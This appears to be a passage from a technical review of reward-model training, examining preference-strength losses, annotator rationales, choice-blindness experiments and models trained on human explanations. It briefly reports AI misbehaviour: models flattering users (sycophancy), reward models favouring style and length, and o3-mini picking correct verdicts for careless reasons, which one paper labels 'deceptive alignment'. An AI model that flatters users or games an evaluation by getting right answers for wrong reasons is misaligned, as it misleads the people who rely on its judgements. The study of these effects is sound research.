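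None of the losses stopped the models from rewarding style. Of the 36 models trained, including those that used two further variants of ordinal regression, 34 scored below 50% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Most also did little better than chance on code.

The results for one of those variants suggest that chance affected many of these scores. The ordered logit with separate thresholds for the two directions could have learned symmetric ones, but it did worse than the symmetric version in ten of twelve settings, and by an average of 3.5 points across all twelve. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric, but unstable training seems a likelier explanation, because three extra thresholds should not cause that much overfitting in a model with billions of parameters. Each score comes from one run with the same random seed, so it is impossible to tell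 how much a repeat would change it.

### The missing plain model

The main tables in *Beyond Binary Preferences* compare ways of using preference strength but include no model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores strength. They therefore cannot show whether any of the methods is better than ignoring it.

The researchers compare the ordered logit with a plain model only in an error analysis, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the ordered logit 282, a reduction of 35%. This reduction is large, but it comes from the setting where the ordered logit had its biggest lead over the older losses. The count is also hard to reconcile with the main results. 282 errors in 2,985 pairs is an error rate of 9.4%, but the main results for the ordered logit in this setting include error rates of 27.2% in Chat-Hard and 19.6% in Reasoning,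 the largest category. The researchers may have used a different saved version of the model or a different scoring method.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordered logit's errors were 87% smaller on average. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.827 points higher on average, compared with 0.501 for the ordered logit. The plain model's largest errors were about 20 points, while the ordered logit had none above 2.5. They conclude that the ordered logit is wrong mainly on ambiguous pairs and would be safer to use in reinforcement learning.

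But the two models may score on different scales. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6, almost exactly the ordered logit's figures, without changing any rankings. A difference in scale is likely because the penalty on the thresholds also limits the ordered logit's scores, which in a similar run stayed between about −2 and 2 on held-out data. The plain loss has no such limit, and the best Bradley–Terry model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A fairer test would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical score gap on pairs it ranks correctly.

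Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train with an older loss and fit the thresholds afterwards. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordered logit's predicted grade was off by 1.06 grades on average, compared with 1.73 to 2.67 for the older losses with thresholds fitted later. They conclude that a model must learn scores and thresholds together.

Those later-fitted thresholds performed suspiciously badly. Judging by the published distribution of grades, always predicting "no preference" would give an average error of about 1.4, lower than any of theirs. The likely cause is that the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same pairs the models had trained on, where the score gaps would be unusually wide. Fitting them to fresh pairs might have brought their error much closer to the ordered logit's. The ordered logit's error of 1.06 is also lower than 1.4, so it did learn something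 about strength.

### How precise the grades need to be

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the training grades to see how well the ordered logit would cope. In one test, they moved grades one step up or down the seven-point scale at random. In another, they replaced grades with random ones. These are the RewardBench scores for Llama trained on HelpSteer2:

| Share of grades changed | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
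|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving half the grades up one step and the other half down one step left the score essentially unchanged. The researchers call this robustness and credit the learned thresholds, but no shift in the thresholds could correct for both changes.

A simpler explanation is that the exact grade matters little for ranking. Moving a grade by one step never reverses a choice. "Much better" either stays the same or becomes "better", and "slightly better" becomes either "better" or no preference. By contrast, replacing 25% of grades at random reverses about 11% of clear preferences, and this did more damage than moving every grade by one step. Results on these benchmarks seem to depend mostly on the direction of preference, and a rough idea of strength may be as useful as a precise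 one.

The first column also suggests how much scores vary by chance. They range from 80.8 to 84.6 with no steady trend, and the researchers say they are not meaningfully different from the score with clean data. By that standard, few of the differences between losses in their main results are meaningful either.

Liu and colleagues tested how many grades are useful by simulating annotators whose grades match their theory. They trained two small models with soft labels, five times for each scale:

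| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two (A or B) | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three (with a tie) | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

These are RewardBench accuracies. Adding a tie improved them by about 3.5 points, and two further grades added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset barely changed. The extra grades would probably help less with labels from real annotators. The result also suggests that a scheme with no tie option may lose more by omitting ties than it gains by dividing each side into finer grades.

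In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the clear choices with ties, keeping the total at 32,768 records. The Llama model's RewardBench accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 76.6% without ties, and the Gemma model's rose from 83.2% to 84.9%. The ties had a much larger effect on how well the models' predicted probabilities matched the simulated population. The average loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Models trained only on clear choices had become far too confident, which accuracy does not show because it counts only correct rankings.

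### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues distrust strength ratings because annotators read the scale differently. Research on other subjects has found that people answer more consistently when they compare items than when they rate them. Chittepu and colleagues therefore propose showing an annotator two comparison records and asking which preference is stronger. They call this a preference over preferences.

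Suppose an annotator prefers a correct spelling of "necessary" to a misspelling in one pair, prefers a warning about a dangerous drug interaction to false reassurance in another, and says that the second preference is stronger. Training then uses the model's current reward gap for the spelling pair as the margin for the drug pair. If the gaps are 2 for spelling and 1 for drugs, the loss is −log σ(1 − 2) = 1.313, and reducing it widens the drug gap. The method holds the spelling gap fixed during this step because training could otherwise also reduce the loss by narrowing that gap or reversing the preference for the correct spelling.

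Annotators don't have to choose a number, but each record still gets its own margin, which can be any value up to a limit the developer sets. Only the order of the preferences matters, as in Kaufmann and colleagues' ranking method. A developer can also avoid the annotator's scale by estimating strength from the gap between the scores that reward models give the two responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with ten models in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*.

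Chittepu and colleagues built their method into DPO and tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses. They used those scores to decide which of two preferences was stronger, then hid the scores from their own method. They tried two ways of choosing the pairs of preferences. "Balanced" pairing gives every preference an equal number of turns as the stronger one, while random pairing gives strong preferences more turns. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six runs:

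| Method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| Margin from the scores | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Scaled by the scores | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Preferences over preferences, balanced | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |

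The last column shows how often UltraRM, a reward model from the UltraFeedback project, scored the model's response higher than plain DPO's. Balanced pairing ranked far more test pairs correctly, mostly ones with weak preferences, but random pairing produced better responses. The researchers suggest that balanced pairing fits weak and noisy preferences more closely but strong ones less closely. If so, a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well the resulting language model responds.

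Random pairing also beat the margin taken from the true scores, which is surprising because the scores contain all the information in the strength comparisons and more. Extra training may explain part of this. The new method trained on two strength comparisons for every original record, which doubled its training budget. Chittepu and colleagues varied the number of strength comparisons per record in a smaller experiment with 7,500 records. With one per record, random pairing won 57% of the time against plain DPO, while the margin from the scores won 60%. Random pairing won 71% with two and 77% with four. A fair comparison would have given the other methods the same number of training steps.

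The gain in accuracy from balanced pairing may not depend on the strength labels. Accuracy rose slightly when the researchers reversed some of the labels at random. They reversed up to half of them, at which point the labels contain no information about which preference is stronger.

Finally, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two preferences was stronger, using pairs drawn from 5,000 records. Random pairing won 65% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 58% for the margin from the scores, again with twice the training. On RewardBench, random pairing scored 73.5, slightly below plain DPO's 73.9. No human annotator took part in either experiment, so neither tested the original argument that people judge relative strength more reliably than they rate it. People might also find the task harder than it sounds, since they would have to keep two prompts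 and four responses in mind.

### The size of the gain

The next table shows the best result using strength from each experiment that also had a plain model. The experiments combine RewardBench's categories in different ways, so scores are comparable only within a row. The percentages for Afsharrad and colleagues come from their error counts.

| Experiment | Source of strength | Plain | With strength | Change in errors |
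|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, from base model | People | 91.5 | 92.7 | −14% |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, from ratings model | People | 92.7 | 93.7 | −14% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, Llama | People | 85.5 | 90.6 | −35% |
| Chittepu and colleagues, full data | Language models' scores | 75.5 | 78.9 | −14% |
| Chittepu and colleagues, 5,000 records | Language models' scores | 73.9 | 73.5 | +1% |
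| Liu and colleagues, Llama | Simulation | 76.7 | 81.0 | −19% |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma | Simulation | 82.4 | 85.8 | −20% |

A reasonable estimate is that stated strength can reduce errors by about one in seven when the dataset is small and the loss is suitable. This is probably high, because the table shows only the best method in each experiment. Simulated annotators who made ideal use of their scale reduced errors by only about one in five, so the 35% reduction in Afsharrad and colleagues' single comparison looks more like a lucky pair of runs than a typical result. For a dataset as large as Meta's, the best available evidence is that the company stopped using strength in the loss.

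There is less evidence on whether training on strength makes the reward gaps more meaningful. Chittepu and colleagues found that the correlation between their models' gaps and the differences in UltraFeedback scores was 0.29 for plain DPO, 0.34 with margins from the scores and 0.36 with random pairing. Training on strength therefore raised the correlation slightly, but most of the variation remained unexplained, even though the training signal came from the same kind of scores.

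An inexpensive experiment would help to settle how much the strength grades contribute. A developer could shuffle the grades among the records without changing the choices, then train several models on the shuffled grades and several on the originals. If both sets of models performed equally well, the benefit would have come from the form of the loss and not from the annotators' grades.

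## What annotators write in rationales and whether it explains their choices

A rationale can explain a choice only if it gives the reasons that led to it. Psychologists have long doubted that people explain their own choices accurately, and a recent experiment extends those doubts to comparisons of AI responses.

### What the rationales contain

The rationales in HelpSteer2-Preference average about four sentences and 490 characters. Just over half contain the word "because", and 98% mention both responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues base these figures on 6,618 rationales, at most one per pair.

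The researchers had already discarded the 7.6% of explanations that stated no overall preference. Some of these called the responses equal, even though annotators had to choose one, and others listed each response's strengths and weaknesses without comparing them. The researchers could have added the missing preference from the annotator's grade, but they worried that it might contradict the rest of the text. Their caution was sensible for training data, but records in which the grade contradicts the explanation are among the most worth reading for an auditor.

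For each pair, the researchers then picked a rationale at random from annotators whose own grade matched the overall grade. This leaves out everyone who disagreed with the result, and it also leaves out every pair that averaged zero, because no annotator could give a grade of zero. The sample therefore has too few close decisions, where tone or length would be most likely to determine the choice.

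The researchers used a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, to find out what the rationales discuss. They gave it one rationale at a time with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the comparison discusses "the correctness or completeness of the response(s)". They asked about the five qualities that annotators had rated and about 24 factors from an earlier study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

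The HelpSteer3-Preference team used a simpler method and counted the rationales that contain at least one word from a list for each quality. Wang, Zeng and colleagues applied it to both datasets:

| Topic | HelpSteer2, language model | HelpSteer2, keywords | HelpSteer3, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
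| Verbosity | 23.6% | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 17.1% | 9.2% |
| Style | 5.9% | – | – |
| Sycophancy | 1.4% | – | – |

"Style" here means tone, because the ten questions in this group covered qualities such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness, not formatting. The 5.9% therefore understates how often annotators wrote about presentation. The model identified 13.5% of rationales as discussing how well structured a response is.

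Most of the sycophancy figure comes from rationales that discuss whether a response matches the user's writing style (1.0%). Only 0.3% discuss agreement with opinions the user had stated, and 0.03%, or about two rationales, discuss agreement with opinions the user had implied. The model's only input was the rationale, so the figure does not measure whether a response flattered the user. If an annotator called a response accurate because it confirmed what the user already believed, the rationale would count towards correctness.

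The keyword counts can also misclassify rationales. "Easier to understand" counts towards correctness as well as complexity, because "understand" is on the correctness list. "List" counts towards coherence even if the annotator is only repeating that the user asked for one. The two teams also got very different results from the same keywords and dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues reported correctness words in 12.9% of HelpSteer2 rationales and coherence words in 3.5%, compared with 67.7% and 66.5% in the later count. The earlier figures are hard to believe, since the coherence list includes words as common as "clear", "relevant" and "format" and the rationales are four sentences long.

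HelpSteer3 rationales are less than half as long, so a lower share does not mean annotators cared less about a topic. Use of words about helpfulness fell by more than half, while use of words about correctness fell by about a quarter. The drop may be larger for helpfulness because annotators had already explained each helpfulness score in a separate field. The multilingual rationales average 144 characters, including about 40 for the compulsory opening sentence.

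The subject of the prompt also affects what annotators write. Words about correctness appear in 62.4% of rationales for science prompts, compared with 49.4% for general ones. Words about length and detail are most common for code, at 38.0%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which asked annotators to check whether code had enough comments.

### What a rationale can expose

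In NVIDIA's guidelines, the sample rationale for the lettered list about oxygen mentions the capital letters and the errors about respiration in Response 2. The stored choice would record only that Response 1 is much better, so a developer could not tell from it whether the annotator had noticed either fault or had just liked the advice about planting trees. The rationale also lets an auditor check the grade against the rule, which allows "much better" when only one response follows the instructions. This rationale comes from a training example, so those written by busy annotators will often be less clear.

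Another sample rationale points to a gap in the guidelines. The longer of two correct responses to a question about photosynthesis is rated "slightly better", partly because it "gives additional facts". Under the guidelines, an incomplete answer counts as less correct, and "slightly better" applies only when the responses are equally correct. If the extra facts make the answer more complete, the grade should be higher. If they don't, it is unclear why they count in its favour, since annotators should penalise irrelevant information. A developer who found many rationales like this would know that the rule on extra detail needed rewriting.

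The same kind of check can be useful in HelpSteer3-Preference, where verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Yet nearly a third of the rationales contain a word about length or detail. Some of these annotators will have meant that a response was complete, and others may have used length to break a tie, which the guidelines allow. An auditor would have to read the rationales to find the annotators who simply rewarded length.

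Rationales can also keep a developer from misreading a pattern in the choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features of responses that predict which one people choose. In one of them, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Dislike of environmentalism was a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

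A reward model trained only on the choices could learn to penalise the topic even where it matters. Annotators' explanations could reveal the problem sooner if annotators used them to complain that a response had strayed from the question. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that annotators explained 44% of their choices. One wrote that they preferred a response "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Human reviewers audited these explanations to check quality, alongside attention tests.

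### Whether people know their own reasons

All of these uses assume that annotators can report what influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts two well-known experiments that suggest people often can't. In the first, reported by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, people chose from four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned its position, and people explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

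In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

The stockings result may have a parallel in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators chose Response 2 slightly more often than Response 1. If reading order caused the difference, annotators are unlikely to have given it as a reason in their rationales.

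Wu tested choice blindness on AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and explained ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the explanation page showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their selection. The page did not label the response A or B and no longer showed the other one.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. All 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed every swap. When people did not object, an auditor could not have identified their explanations by length or writing time, because both were about the same as for genuine explanations.

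One participant chose a response that explained the name "morning star" for Lucifer by linking it to Venus. The page then showed the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about how bright the planet is.

However, most explanations were not like this one. Wu used language models to classify what each explanation referred to, then checked the results by hand:

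| Content of the explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the response shown is the wrong one | 9.0% |
| Describes the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Only a fifth of the explanations were clearly invented for a response the person had rejected. More than two fifths still contained evidence of the real choice. Wu attributes the 34.5% to implicit memory, but these people may also have consciously remembered their choice and written about it without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed the swap but not bothered to report it. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% measures how often people didn't report a swap, which is probably higher than the share who were unaware of it.

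The vague explanations may matter more in practice. "Good response. I like it" would fit any choice, so an auditor learns nothing from it, even if it is sincere. NVIDIA's later ban on vague statements therefore makes sense, although annotators can still invent specific explanations.

The experiment also differs from careful annotation in ways that should make swaps easier to miss. HelpSteer annotators had detailed guidelines and scored both responses before explaining their preference. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original choices only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance, so many of the pairs probably had no obvious winner. People with little reason to prefer either response have little reason to object to a swap. The experiment shows that people can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made, but not how often annotators' reasons are wrong when their choices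 haven't been swapped.

### Comparing stated reasons with choices

Researchers can also test stated reasons by checking whether they match the features that predict people's choices. Movva and colleagues find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". On average, each pair differs in about four of the 32 features found for its dataset. The researchers measure how well each feature predicts the choice while holding the difference in length constant.

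They compared the features with 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment, which the autoencoder had not seen. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features on which the two responses differed, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the rest. This is good evidence that annotators describe real differences between responses, but much weaker evidence that those differences decided their choices, because a person inventing a reason would also look for it in the text. The participant who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer also described a real feature of that answer.

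Formatting would make a better test because its apparent effect is large. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 48 percentage points. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. If formatting alone caused the 48-point difference, reversing the formats would change at least 48% of choices in pairs that differ this way, so roughly half of the explanations for those pairs should mention formatting.

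The overall match rate cannot show whether annotators mention formatting when it affects their choices. No single feature matched more than 866 of the 5,000 explanations, or 17%, but many of the pairs may not have differed in formatting. A researcher would need to count how many explanations mention formatting among only the pairs that differed in it. Even a low count would not prove that annotators left out their real reason, because the bulleted responses may also have been more specific or easier to follow. The sustainability example shows that a feature can predict choices without being what people cared about.

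The evidence on length is similarly indirect. Zhang and colleagues looked only at pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so their figure of 44% for length is not comparable with the 23.6% of rationales that discuss verbosity. A reward model that Wu trained on Anthropic's comparisons gave slightly higher scores to longer responses (a correlation of 0.16). This could mean that people like length or that longer answers were often better. Annotators who like length can also express that preference in approved terms by calling a response "thorough" or "comprehensive".

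### Why annotators rarely mention tone or flattery

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that few of their rationales mention style or sycophancy, and they take this as a sign that their guidance worked and annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but annotators swayed by a friendly tone would probably have written much the same thing, because neither the five qualities they had just scored nor their order of priorities included tone. The HelpSteer3 code rationales show how readily annotators follow instructions when writing, and they would do so whether the instructions changed their choices or only their explanations.

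Annotators may also have had little to mention. A response cannot agree with the user's opinion if the user never expressed one, and an annotator has no reason to discuss politeness when both responses are equally polite. The researchers could check this by asking a language model their questions about tone and flattery again, this time about the responses rather than the rationales. If only 3% of pairs contained responses that differed in how much they agreed with the user, a mention rate of 1.4% would not be low.

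If enough pairs do differ, the next step is to test whether tone predicts choices between responses that are equally correct and helpful, as it often does in other datasets. Movva and colleagues found that a neutral, formal tone raised a response's predicted chance of winning by 9 points in PRISM, while slang raised it by 7 points in comparisons from Reddit. Their seven datasets do not include HelpSteer2, but the same method would work there. If tone had no effect on HelpSteer2 choices, the guidance probably worked. An effect would suggest that annotators left something out of their rationales, although a friendlier response might also be better in some way that the ratings did not capture.

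An experiment could rule that out. Researchers could add a sentence agreeing with the user's opinion to one response in each pair, then show this version to half the annotators and the original to the rest. Suppose the response wins 50% of the time without the sentence and 60% with it. The sentence must then have swayed at least 10% of the annotators who saw it. If only 1% of them mentioned it in their rationales, at least nine in ten of those it swayed left it out.

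This would still not show whether annotators were hiding the reason or unaware of it. To find out, the researchers could give everyone the same guidelines for choosing but vary the rationale instructions, which would appear only after the choice. One group would get the usual instructions, and the other would be told that any honest reason is acceptable, including tone or agreement with the user. If the second group mentioned the added sentence much more often, the usual instructions had kept annotators from giving a reason they knew about. If not, annotators were probably unaware of the influence, and better rationale instructions would not help.

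Another test takes less work because it needs no edited responses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether preferences stay the same when the responses are shown in a different order, and the same check can be used for reasons. Suppose an annotator prefers the second response for its accuracy, then sees the pair in reverse order and prefers the other response, also for its accuracy. The annotator would have given an approved reason both times, but accuracy cannot explain both choices.

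## Models trained on rationales

A rationale can help train a model even if it misreports the annotator's reasons, as long as it points to an important difference between the responses. Whether it helps depends on how researchers use it in training. When NVIDIA's researchers trained a model to reproduce annotators' explanations, it judged responses less accurately than a model trained on the choices alone. Later teams had more success using human explanations to grade model-written ones.

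### The original experiment

The idea of training models on rationales comes from Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Their task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 1,800 reviews with known labels, one of the researchers highlighted the passages that supported the label, such as "the romance was enchanting". A typical review had eight or nine highlights.

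For each highlighted passage, the researchers made a copy of the review without it. They then trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by at least a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. With highlights on only half of those reviews, accuracy was 91.7%. Most annotators took about twice as long per review when they also highlighted passages, but the extra time was probably worthwhile, since training on 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly better than training on 1,600 without highlights.

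The classifier started with no knowledge of English and represented each review as a list of its words. Highlights helped it learn that "enchanting" mattered and the plot summary did not. A modern language model already has this knowledge, so it has less to gain from highlights.

Highlights also leave out how the annotator interpreted a passage. In four cases, two annotators highlighted some of the same words, one to support a positive verdict and the other to support a negative one. One of these passages described a film that "all comes together" despite "its numerous flaws". A written reason would have shown which half of the sentence each annotator had in mind.

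Researchers have since used rationales to train models in three main ways. A model can learn to write a rationale before giving its verdict. The rationale can supply extra labels or features, as the highlights did. It can also provide criteria for scoring the model's own assessments.

### Copying the annotators' explanations

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried the most direct method with HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read a prompt and two responses, write the annotator's explanation and finish with a sentence naming the better response. They also tried shorter targets, down to the bare label "Response 1" or "Response 2". These are the RewardBench scores, with two scalar reward models (ones that output only a score) for comparison:

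| Training target | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| One rationale per pair | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| Up to three rationales per pair | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Verdict sentence only | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Bare label | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Scalar model, plain loss | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
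| Best scalar model | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |

The model that scored 94.1 is not a fair comparison, because it also learned from the separate helpfulness ratings and used the scaled loss. The scalar model with the plain loss learned only from choices, like the bare-label model, and scored just 1.5 points higher.

Adding full rationales to the bare label lowered the overall score by 1.9 points. Most of the drop came from Reasoning, where the score fell by 6.0 points to slightly below that of the untrained model. In Chat-Hard, the category most like the training data, the score rose by 2.2 points. The model may therefore have learned something from the explanations about ordinary conversation that did not carry over to maths and code.

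Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the model works out why one response is better more effectively on its own than by following human explanations. They also think that choosing between two responses is harder than scoring one, because the model must in effect score both and then compare the scores. Another possible cause is that the training loss covers every word of the target. A 490-character rationale has roughly 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and very few of them indicate which response won, so most of the training goes into matching the annotators' wording.

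The 1.9-point drop could come largely from the format or from chance, because the verdict sentence scored 1.6 points lower than the bare label while containing little more information. The result therefore does not show that reasons are harmful. The researchers note that they had only about 6,600 general-purpose tasks and that annotators wrote in free form. They expect that a larger dataset, another subject or more structured instructions could change the outcome.

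Using up to three annotators' rationales for each pair instead of one raised the score by 2.0 points. Adding a copy of each record with the two responses swapped raised it by 1.3 points, probably because this cancelled the annotators' slight preference for Response 2.

### Rewarding the verdict and leaving the text free

About half a year later, Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained generative reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference and beat their best scalar model by 84.2 to 82.4 on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the best generative model scored 75.1 and the best scalar model 73.7. The dataset includes an annotator's written reason for every judgement, but the training method did not use these reasons, so they don't explain the improvement.

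The researchers used reinforcement learning, following an approach developed for DeepSeek-GRM. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, DeepSeek-GRM also writes its own principles for scoring. NVIDIA's model received scoring guidelines in its prompt. It wrote eight assessments of each pair, each ending with helpfulness scores for the two responses and a ranking from 1 to 6. Training made the more accurate assessments more likely.

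The reward subtracts one point for each point by which these numbers differ from the annotators'. Suppose annotators rated the responses 4 and 2 and called the first one "better", which is 2 on the ranking scale. An assessment that ends with ratings of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 ("slightly better") loses one point for the second rating and one for the ranking. A badly formatted answer loses 100. The reward doesn't depend on what the text before the numbers says or on the annotators' rationales. The result therefore supports collecting ratings and strength grades, but gives no reason to collect written rationales.

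The generative models also had a different starting point. The scalar models began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the generative ones began as a 49-billion-parameter descendant of that model with extra training in reasoning. These are the RM-Bench scores:

| Model | Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar | Multilingual | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 82.4 |
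| Best generative | Multilingual | 77.2 | 91.9 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 84.2 |
| Scalar | All | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| Generative, from the reasoning model | All | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 |
| Generative, from the same model as the scalar | All | 66.7 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 91.4 | 72.5 |

When scalar and generative models started from the same model and used the same data, the scalar model scored 6.0 points higher. The generative method helped only with a model that could already reason, and then mainly in maths and code, where working through an answer exposes errors. In Chat, the best generative model scored 9.0 points lower than the best scalar model.

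Writing an assessment also takes much more computation. A scalar model needs about as much as it takes to produce one token, while a generative model may write hundreds of tokens. Wang, Zeng and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold per judgement. Training the generative model on the full dataset took 3,264 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight H100 chips), compared with 30 for the scalar model. Averaging 32 assessments of each pair raised the best RM-Bench score to 85.5 but multiplied the computation per judgement by a further 32. The researchers consider such models impractical for most reinforcement learning and more useful for small evaluations.

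### Human reasons as a marking scheme

A model rewarded only for its verdict can often pick the right response for a bad reason, since there are only two to choose from, and training will then reinforce that reason too.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give the same reasons as people. They used GPT-5 to break HelpSteer3's human rationales into short, specific points and removed vague ones. They then had models list their own reasons, and another language model matched the two lists one to one. A model's score is the average share of the human points that its reasons matched.

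In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotator preferred Response B because A never named Tips, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, though B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but found none of them. It praised B's emojis and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking the length.

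Across the whole test, the two models picked the winner about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones only about half as often as the other model's. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, a term that usually refers to a model hiding its goals. The test gives no evidence that o3-mini was hiding anything, only that it judged carelessly and still picked the winner.

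They then built the human points into the reward. An assessment with the wrong verdict gets a reward of zero. If the verdict is right, the reward depends on how many human points the model lists and how near the top they are. Suppose the annotator made four points and the model matches two of them. If these are first and third in its list, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

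This method scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 percentage points higher than training on verdicts alone. The share of human-written points that the model found rose from 25% to 37%. Training a language model with the reward model also improved its creative writing, by 7% on one test. This is the best evidence so far that human explanations contain useful information that the choices lack. But an improvement over verdict-only training does not show that a person had to write the points.

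The reward also treats the annotator's list as complete. A model gets no credit for finding a real error that the annotator missed, and listing that error first lowers the credit for its other points. Even the best models found only about 40% of the human points. That might be close to the human level, which could be checked by measuring how many of one annotator's points a second annotator makes.

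Developers may not need a rationale for every record. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, combined 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons that had human critiques with 48,000 from other datasets that had only a choice. A language model turned the critiques into lists of key points, and the researchers trained a second model to write similar lists for any pair. A third model then checked which points the reward model's assessment covered correctly, missed or got wrong. Its score is:

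2 × correct / (2 × correct + missed + 2 × wrong)

An assessment that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. Only assessments with the right verdict earn this credit, as in Wang, Liu and colleagues' method.

The key points also help with pairs that the reward model gets wrong every time. Training on verdicts doesn't help with these pairs, because every attempt receives the same reward. Li and colleagues show the model which key points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the winner, and let it try again. If the new verdict is right, the model learns from that attempt.

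The method beat verdict-only training on all seven benchmarks for both models trained. It also beat two other ways of using human critiques. One of these, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), rewards a model when its critique resembles the human one. That paper reports that the similarity measure is 85.71% accurate and attributes unstable training to the measure's errors. It also acknowledges that human critiques may prove unnecessary.

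### Reason tags in reinforcement learning

Annotators can also give a rationale by ticking a box. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of routes taken by a simulated robot across rough ground. Annotators chose the better of two routes and tagged their reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A small neural network learned to predict both the choice and the tags. The researchers then added its scores to the ordinary reward for reaching the goal and trained the robot on the total.

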